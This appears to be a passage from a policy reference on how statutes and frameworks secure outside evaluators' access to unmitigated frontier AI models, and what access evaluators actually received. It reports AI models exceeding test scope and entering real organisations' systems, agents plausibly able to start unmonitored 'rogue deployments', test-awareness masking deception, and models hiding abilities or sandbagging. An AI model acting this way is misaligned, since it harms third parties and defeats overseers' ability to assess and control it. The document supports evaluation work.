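The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a much lighter draft federal statute, would require developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI research over three years to publish a safety framework. The framework would have to describe when and how they use independent third parties, how far outsiders can reproduce their tests, and "any constraints on third-party access or publication". The Federal Trade Commission would enforce these requirements as a rule against unfair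 or deceptive practices.

Ball's draft would not give anyone access to a model, but it would require companies to disclose more than California's SB 53 does. A company would have to disclose how it constrains outsiders' access, including when it gives them only the public product. The July 2025 version of SB 53 had a similar requirement, but the version that passed does not. However, a company could describe its constraints very generally under Ball's draft, for example as "limits needed for security", and put the details in the confidential annex that the draft allows.

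The draft's definition of "developer" would also create a problem if another law borrowed it. It counts anyone who fine-tunes a model, including an outside evaluator, as the developer of the fine-tuned version. This does little harm in Ball's draft, because the duty to publish a safety framework applies only to companies that spend at least $1 billion. In a law with lower thresholds, an evaluator could take on a developer's duties just by fine-tuning a model for a test.

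In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the campaign group that criticised SB 53, published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law. It would cover developers that train a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training. Government examiners would check whether each developer follows its safety framework and whether the framework meets federal minimum standards. Private verifiers would join them only after the government certified that enough qualified ones existed. In the final phase, two verifiers would examine each type of risk, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government. This would partly solve a problem in the FRONTIER Act, which lets a company look for an undemanding verifier.

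The blueprint gives verifiers "appropriate and secure access" to internal records when the regulator orders an examination of a company's filings on automated AI research. It doesn't otherwise specify what verifiers may see. Government teams would test "frontier systems" against the capability thresholds in each developer's framework, but ARI doesn't specify which version they would get. They could hardly test a hacking threshold on a model that refuses to hack, so the task implies an unmitigated version. A statute based on the blueprint should explicitly require access to that version, because a developer could otherwise argue, as in Illinois, that records are enough.

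The blueprint has a more promising way to raise standards over time. The regulator would review them periodically, and "proven feasibility informs the floor but does not cap it". If one developer showed that outsiders could fine-tune its model safely, the regulator could require other developers to allow it at the next review. Under the EU Code's definition of best practice, by contrast, each developer that is reluctant to give access helps the others avoid having to give it. ARI's approach does give developers a reason not to be the first to offer more access, but the regulator could still act on independent research. The blueprint would also let states require more than federal law does, including fine-tuning access, whereas the FRONTIER Act would prevent states from doing so.

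### Licensed private verifiers

Other proposals rely mainly on private verifiers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers opt into oversight by private bodies that the government authorises. In return, developers would gain protection from civil liability when customers misuse their models. A body could refuse to certify a developer that withheld a helpful-only version, and the developer would then lose this protection. But the bodies would compete on cost and methods of verification, so a developer might prefer one that tested only the public product. The proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, and the government could add another by authorising only bodies that test unmitigated versions.

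*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) warns that support for these organizations is growing faster than work on how to design them. Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 that lets the state select up to five verifiers for a pilot programme. An Ohio bill from December 2025 would create a voluntary licence.

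Kalkar and colleagues recommend that a verifier's finding apply only to the version it assessed, and that the record list anything excluded from the review. A verifier that had tested only the public product would have to say so, and couldn't certify what the model can do without its refusals. This would make a favourable finding worth less, though it wouldn't force the developer to provide another version.

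### The academic case for deeper access

Academic researchers had argued for deeper access before most of these proposals appeared. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites Bucknall and Trager (2023) as one of the proposals to match the level of access to the risk. The technical controls would range from an interface that returns only outputs to secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments where an evaluator can check a model's parameters. In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access isn't enough for many rigorous audits. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on that work to argue that an evaluator can't examine many safety properties through outputs alone, even with full control over the test's design.

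The EU Code has adopted much of this, but the American state laws have not. The Code lists activations and gradients and makes access depend on what the evaluation needs. Deeper access doesn't replace access to an unmitigated version, because an evaluator who can read every activation of the public model may still be studying a model that refuses requests.

### Standards that a law could adopt

A legislature can require developers to follow a privately published standard instead of writing its own access rules. One candidate is AEF-1 (Stosz et al., 2025), a standard for independent evaluations. As summarized by Adan and colleagues, it calls for sufficient technical access, enough computing power and time, and evaluator control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. Technical access means at least open-ended queries and ideally access to the model's internals.

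If a statute copied this wording unchanged, its access clause would be weak. A developer could allow open-ended queries to the public product and claim to have met the minimum, and the terms qualified by "ideally" would not be binding. An evaluator could respond that access isn't sufficient if the model refuses the test. The requirement that evaluators control their methods may also help with fine-tuning, because a developer that insists on choosing the training data is choosing part of the method.

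AEF-1 might be more useful as a condition for recognising an evaluation. A law could treat an evaluation as independent only if it met the standard, so a developer that gave too little access couldn't rely on the result. That would work where the developer needs an independent evaluation, for example to obtain a permit or liability protection.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a more specific template, written as the policy of an imaginary developer and based mainly on the EU Code. In section 3.2 of the November 18, 2025 version, the developer promises evaluation teams helpful-only versions, or "whichever versions have the fewer safety mitigations implemented", and "fine-tuning access to enable comprehensive testing". The August 13 version promised high rate limits in the same place, but not fine-tuning access. By adding fine-tuning access, METR restored what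 the EU drafters had removed from their access rules between March and July. METR also made access to activations and gradients less certain by adding "as appropriate".

Section 3.2 probably covers outside evaluators, since it mentions them when discussing staffing. The August version explicitly applied the evaluation standards equally to internal and external assessments before release. But the separate section on outside evaluators after release lists access to the most capable version of the model, the version with the fewest mitigations, and the reasoning traces of both, but not fine-tuning. A company that copied the template could therefore argue that outsiders may fine-tune the model before release but not afterwards.

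METR says the template isn't what it would recommend without regulatory requirements, so an evaluator can't cite it as METR's view of good practice. The template could still have legal force in California, where a large developer that published it as its safety framework would have to keep the promise of fine-tuning access. Legislators could also copy the wording, because METR released the template into the public domain.

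Anthropic's proposal left open which employee an embedded evaluator should be compared with. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) offers a possible answer by proposing the same access as senior staff who carry out similar risk assessments or senior alignment researchers, "as appropriate", with the terms settled before the review begins. Alignment researchers study whether models behave as intended, and would often need a helpful-only version of a model and the ability to fine-tune it. "As appropriate" seems to mean choosing between the two groups, not giving the evaluator less access than either. A developer could still reduce an evaluator's access by restricting its own staff.

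Fortune (2026) reports that AVERI, a nonprofit founded by OpenAI's former policy chief, launched with a paper proposing four "assurance levels" for audits of frontier developers. The levels range from a time-limited audit (AAL-1) to continuous verification designed to withstand deception (AAL-4). They grade how much confidence an audit can provide, whereas Charnock and colleagues' levels, discussed earlier, grade the access itself. A law that required a certain assurance level would therefore also have to specify the model access it needs, or the developer and auditor would have to negotiate that access.

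| Proposal | Recipient | Access | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's draft statute | None | Disclosure of constraints on outsiders' access | None |
| ARI's blueprint | Accredited verifiers | Internal records on AI research | "appropriate and secure" |
| AEF-1, as Adan and colleagues summarise it | Independent evaluators | Open-ended queries, ideally model internals | Sufficient |
| METR's template, November 2025 | Evaluation teams | Helpful-only or least mitigated version, and fine-tuning | "to enable comprehensive testing" |
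| *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* | Embedded evaluators | Same as senior risk or alignment staff | "as appropriate" |

### Naming the version

The simplest way to draft an access clause is to name the version the evaluator must receive, such as "a helpful-only version". The evaluator can see at once whether it has received one, and a court doesn't have to decide what was appropriate. But a reluctant developer can evade the clause by not making such a version, by supplying one that still refuses many requests, or by training one so carelessly that it loses much of its skill.

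The last of these is the hardest to detect, because a low score on a dangerous task looks reassuring. The clause can require a comparison on harmless tasks that neither version refuses. Suppose the public version solves 400 of 500 ordinary programming tasks and the helpful-only version solves 310. The rates are 80% and 62%, so the helpful-only version is a poor stand-in. Some difference is normal, because the same model doesn't solve exactly the same tasks every time. If both versions really solve 80% of such tasks, the difference between two independent runs should stay within about five percentage points 95% of the time:

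1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.05

A clause could therefore allow a gap of five points on a test of this size. As another safeguard, METR's template suggests asking the developer to confirm that no training or modification silently reduced risk-relevant capabilities. It would be easier to punish a developer for a false confirmation than for poor workmanship.

The clause has to require developers to make a helpful-only version, or a developer could avoid the duty by never making one. It should also describe the version by its features, because names go out of date. For example, if developers stopped training models to refuse and relied entirely on filters, they could argue that there was no longer such a thing as a helpful-only version.

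### Naming the result

A drafter can instead specify what the access must achieve, such as "access sufficient to estimate the model's capability without safeguards". This wording can cover methods that don't exist yet. It also covers fine-tuning, without naming it, whenever prompting alone would give a misleading estimate.

The risk is that an evaluator can produce an estimate from almost anything. A developer could offer the public product and a list of known jailbreaks, or hand over its own test report and call that sufficient. It could also run the evaluator's questions itself and return the answers, leaving the evaluator unable to try a different prompt when the model fails. Adan and colleagues found a similar division of work in 12 African evaluation projects and three international testing exercises. In the African projects, evaluators who designed the tests but didn't control the infrastructure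 never achieved more than partial independence. Those cases mostly concern resource shortages and how institutes share work, not reluctant developers, but they show why a clause should let evaluators run the tests themselves.

The clause also needs a standard for "sufficient" that doesn't depend on the developer's opinion. METR's template includes a useful one, though as information for evaluators rather than a condition of access. The test is whether someone with general experience of language models, but no special knowledge of this one, could roughly match the developer's best result using the evaluators' access and a simple existing scaffold. If the developer's staff got the model to solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks, but a competent outsider with the offered access could reach only 25, the access would clearly be insufficient.

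This comparison fails if the developer made little effort, because a best result of 25 is easy to match. The template therefore also asks whether the developer spent at least one person-week eliciting the model's abilities in complex tasks. A statute could set a higher minimum for the most serious risks it covers and require the developer to prove that the access it gave was sufficient. Otherwise, the evaluator would have to prove what it might have found with more access.

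### Leaving the detail to a regulator or standards body

A legislature can also require "adequate access" and leave a regulator or standards body to define it. Technical staff can revise a rule faster than a legislature can amend a statute, and they can set different requirements for biology and hacking. The EU's AI Act shows that this can work, because the Commission's implementing rules added model weights and employee-level access to the forms of access listed in the Act. The Future of Life Institute (2026), commenting on the draft rules, expected this detail to reduce the risk of long legal battles.

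However, a developer may have no definite obligations until the rule exists, and it can lobby for a weak one in the meantime. The result also depends on who writes the standard. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* suggests that standards bodies such as ISO and IEEE codify methods for audits and evaluations, and that national authorities accredit the evaluators. Developers' own organisation, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), has published a report on outside assessments that describes what its member firms do "where appropriate". If a law adopted that practice as its standard, a developer could comply fully while deciding for itself when outside testing was appropriate.

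A statute can limit these problems by setting a minimum level of access that applies from the day the law takes effect and that the regulator may raise but not lower. Evaluators would then still have basic access if the regulator is delayed. If the law adopts a private standard, it should name the edition, because automatically adopting later editions would let a private body change the law, which invites a constitutional challenge in the United States.

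### A specimen clause

These techniques work better together than separately. The following specimen clause is this reference's own and appears in no bill:

*At least 20 business days before making a frontier model available to the public, a developer shall let a qualified independent evaluator run its own tests on a version of the model that has no filters, refuses no more than 2% of the evaluator's test requests, and scores at most 5 percentage points below the public version on harmless tasks. If no such version exists, the developer shall make one. The developer shall also let the evaluator train that version on data of the evaluator's choice, unless the developer shows in writing that the results could not change any decision about release or safeguards. The regulator may add to these duties but may not reduce them.*

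The clause describes the version by its features, so a developer can't avoid the duty by giving the version another name. It lets the version refuse a few requests because even Anthropic's helpful-only snapshot sometimes refused. The exception for fine-tuning makes sense for a model that has already passed the threshold for the strictest safeguards, but not for a model just below that threshold.

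Some gaps remain. A model can give a deliberately weak answer without refusing, so the regulator should count such answers as refusals. The developer also still chooses the evaluator. Having the government assign evaluators, as in the last phase of ARI's blueprint, would partly address this.

The most serious objection is that the clause could force a company to create a dangerous model that wouldn't otherwise exist. The EU Code avoids this with the words "if it exists". The security precautions discussed earlier would reduce the risk. Someone who stole the public model's weights could also train away its refusals, and a developer that had never made such a version itself would know less about what the thief could then do. Making one may not be worthwhile for a model that is weak in every dangerous field, so the law should apply the clause only to models that exceed a lower capability threshold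 in a preliminary test. That test should include some fine-tuning by the developer, because otherwise a model that hides its abilities could escape the clause.

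## What evaluators have received in practice

Of the texts discussed so far, only the EU Code both applies now and calls for companies to give outside evaluators an unmitigated version of their models. If the wording of these texts affects what companies do, the effect should appear first under the Code. Published accounts from late 2025 and 2026 show access growing, most of all at Anthropic, but give little reason to think the Code caused this. The accounts describe several tests of models without some or all of their safeguards, but none describes an outside evaluator fine-tuning a model.

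### The position in November 2025

About four months after the Code's publication, the Future of Life Institute compared outside testing at eight companies with Appendices 3.4 and 3.5. It did this for its AI Safety Index, which grades companies from A+ to F on 30 indicators in six domains. Quantum Zeitgeist's *AI Safety* gives November 8, 2025 as the cut-off for evidence. The institute used system cards and other company documents, evaluators' reports and a survey of the companies. The entries for xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai are based entirely on their survey answers.

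OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai reported giving at least one outside evaluator a helpful-only or base model without filters. Google DeepMind gave its evaluators Gemini 2.5 Pro with its filters off, which would leave its trained refusals in place. Anthropic gave early snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the UK AI Security Institute and to Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, but the entry doesn't specify whether the snapshots had safeguards. The institute found no mention of outside testing at Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

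These entries give the highest level of access any evaluator had, so they are less informative than they look. OpenAI named nine outside testers for GPT-5, including METR, Apollo, the UK institute and the US government's CAISI, and only one may have received the helpful-only or base version. METR could also read chains of thought, and OpenAI confirmed to METR that its findings didn't contradict the company's internal results, as Charnock and colleagues note.

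The Code's indicative time for evaluators is 20 business days, or four working weeks. The longest continuous access was between two and three weeks at OpenAI, between three and five at Google DeepMind, and more than five at xAI. Only xAI clearly exceeded the Code's period, and its figure is self-reported. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is at most five business days, or a quarter of the Code's period.

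Both organisations were testing Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, such as strategic deception, rather than for skill in biology or hacking. A helpful-only version matters less for such tests, since the evaluator wants to know how the released model will behave. The short testing time is a bigger problem. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that fail. They also mention Apollo's concern that Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception might reflect its awareness of being tested. With only a few days, evaluators have little time to build tests that the model wouldn't recognise.

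Evaluators who get longer access have to start on an earlier version of the model, but OpenAI largely dealt with this by giving its testers both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates of GPT-5 Thinking.

### Access in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) moved OpenAI to first place for risk assessment, partly for its "diverse engagement with external testing". Anthropic still ranked first overall, with a C+. xAI, which had reported the longest evaluator access in 2025, fell from fourth place to seventh and got a failing grade. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the largest companies had meanwhile weakened key safety commitments. The index's grades cover much more than evaluator access, so individual cases are better evidence of what evaluators received.

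METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risk that AI agents working inside AI developers might act against the developers' interests. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this access unprecedented. The assessment ran from February 16 to March 16, a span of 21 weekdays that roughly matches the Code's period, although METR was dealing with four companies at once. METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without any human knowing.

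The UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 is the clearest case of an outside evaluator using a model without safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model lacked the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general release models. The model's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and the institute had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

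The institute's standard practice of enabling internet access, which it has since ended, was at least as much to blame for this incident as the lack of safeguards. A company could still cite the incident as a reason to keep safeguards on during outside tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, describes running models without the cyber safeguards they ship with as standard for cybersecurity evaluations. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's rule, mentioned earlier, that external evaluations must now run with its blocking classifiers enabled. If the rule covers government testers too, they now have less access than the UK institute had to Mythos 5.

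Anthropic has given METR its deepest access so far. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated October 15, announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and that the company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. This partly settles which employees an embedded evaluator should be compared with. If those teams can fine-tune an unreleased model, METR presumably can too, but the article doesn't mention fine-tuning.

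The team first assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The assessment ran for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, nearly three times the Code's period. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. However, the team needed data and interviews for this assessment, not a helpful-only model, so the case doesn't show how Anthropic would treat a request to test one for dangerous capabilities.

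In the table, "not stated" marks points on which the sources named above are silent.

| Evaluator and subject | Date | Unmitigated version | Fine-tuning access | Visible reasoning | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute and Apollo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Under a week |
| METR, Apollo, UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and five others, GPT-5 | 2025 | Helpful-only or base version for at least one of them | Not stated | Yes, for METR | Three weeks at most |
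| METR, internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | February 16 to March 16, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | Four-week assessment window |
| UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 | Reported August 4, 2026 | Cyber safeguards off; trained refusals not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| METR team at Anthropic, speed of AI research | August 12 to October 29, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Eleven weeks |

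Companies have offered fine-tuning on custom datasets before, but an evaluator requesting it today has no recent public example to cite.

### When limited access weakened the conclusions

METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, mostly by reading documents and asking questions. For its October 2025 review of a sabotage risk report, METR (2025) received the unredacted text, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, written answers and interviews with key employees. For its review of the sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reports receiving similar documents and answers to more than two dozen questions.

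Another METR review shows that reading a company's case is a poor substitute for testing its model. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but judged the evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. Later evidence, including METR's own evaluations of the model, persuaded it to agree. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report in line with its comments.

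The October 2026 review had narrower access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal risk report, and they described their review as "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they weren't confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. Part of the reason must be that they relied on a single document written by the company. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced employee-like access, and expected different terms in future.

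Deeper access, including a private version of the same risk report and extensive internal data, then led to a sharper disagreement. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Assembling transcripts for METR in August also led Anthropic to find a set that its own search had missed. These transcripts contained a fourth incident in which a Claude model had got into a real organisation's systems during a test.

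The new difficulty was publishing the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a legitimate concern, particularly for details of how a company trains its models. But Bot Mutiny notes METR's view that the public now has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

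The lightweight review came out without redactions, although Anthropic could have vetoed it. Under the newer terms, Anthropic can't veto findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories and decides whether material falls within them. An evaluator who sees more will usually have more to leave out, so a clause that grants deep access also needs a rule on publication. That rule could let someone other than the developer settle disputed redactions. Even full publication wouldn't let everyone check the results, because reproducing a test may require the model's weights, as Hugging Face's chief policy officer, Irene Solaiman, pointed out in remarks reported by EconoTimes.

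### Whether the Code explains the change

Some of the access in the 2025 comparison predated the Code. Google DeepMind's evaluators tested a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro from May 2025, two months before the final text. Anthropic used settings that prevent evaluators' prompts from being stored, which fits the Code's rule on test data, but the Future of Life Institute had already found similar practices for its July 2025 edition. Companies may have been preparing for the Code, whose drafts they had read, but they also had other reasons to protect evaluators' questions.

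Meta hasn't signed the Code, but it gave METR access to its most capable internal models in early 2026, as did three Signatories. If the Code were the main reason companies grant such access, we would expect Meta to have given less. One joint exercise isn't enough to rule that explanation out, since Meta may not have wanted to be the only large developer to decline, but it shows that a company can grant this access without having promised it to the EU.

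American pressure explains part of the change in 2026. Anthropic linked its new arrangements to its September commitment and to the accord that six companies signed with President Trump. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government had asked for time to assess its capabilities. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over their cyber capabilities. The AI Office, by contrast, gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, so the Code may still have a stronger effect.

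### Unpublished access and the next standard

The public record probably understates both access and complaints. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says that only researchers directly involved may know which developer's unreleased model METR is testing and on what timeline, and that they use codenames. Google DeepMind doesn't name its outside evaluators individually. OpenAI has the final say over which parts of an evaluator's report go into its system card. An evaluator could therefore have fine-tuned a model in 2026 without anyone outside the evaluator and the developer knowing.

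Evaluators also have reasons not to criticise developers publicly. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the embedded assessment but did receive free tokens to use the models, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR published the criticism anyway, which makes the criticism more credible. Other evaluators with the same worry may have said nothing, so a lack of complaints about a developer is weak evidence that it gave evaluators adequate access.

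The published cases matter because what the Code counts as best practice depends partly on what the leading companies accept. Anthropic describes testing without cyber safeguards as standard, and an evaluator can quote this to any company that offers only its public product for a hacking test. The reports of helpful-only or base models from OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai support a similar request for biology tests. The lack of published cases of fine-tuning access makes it easier for a company to refuse it. An evaluator that gets such access could help change this by negotiating the right to publish one sentence saying so, which would reveal nothing about the model.
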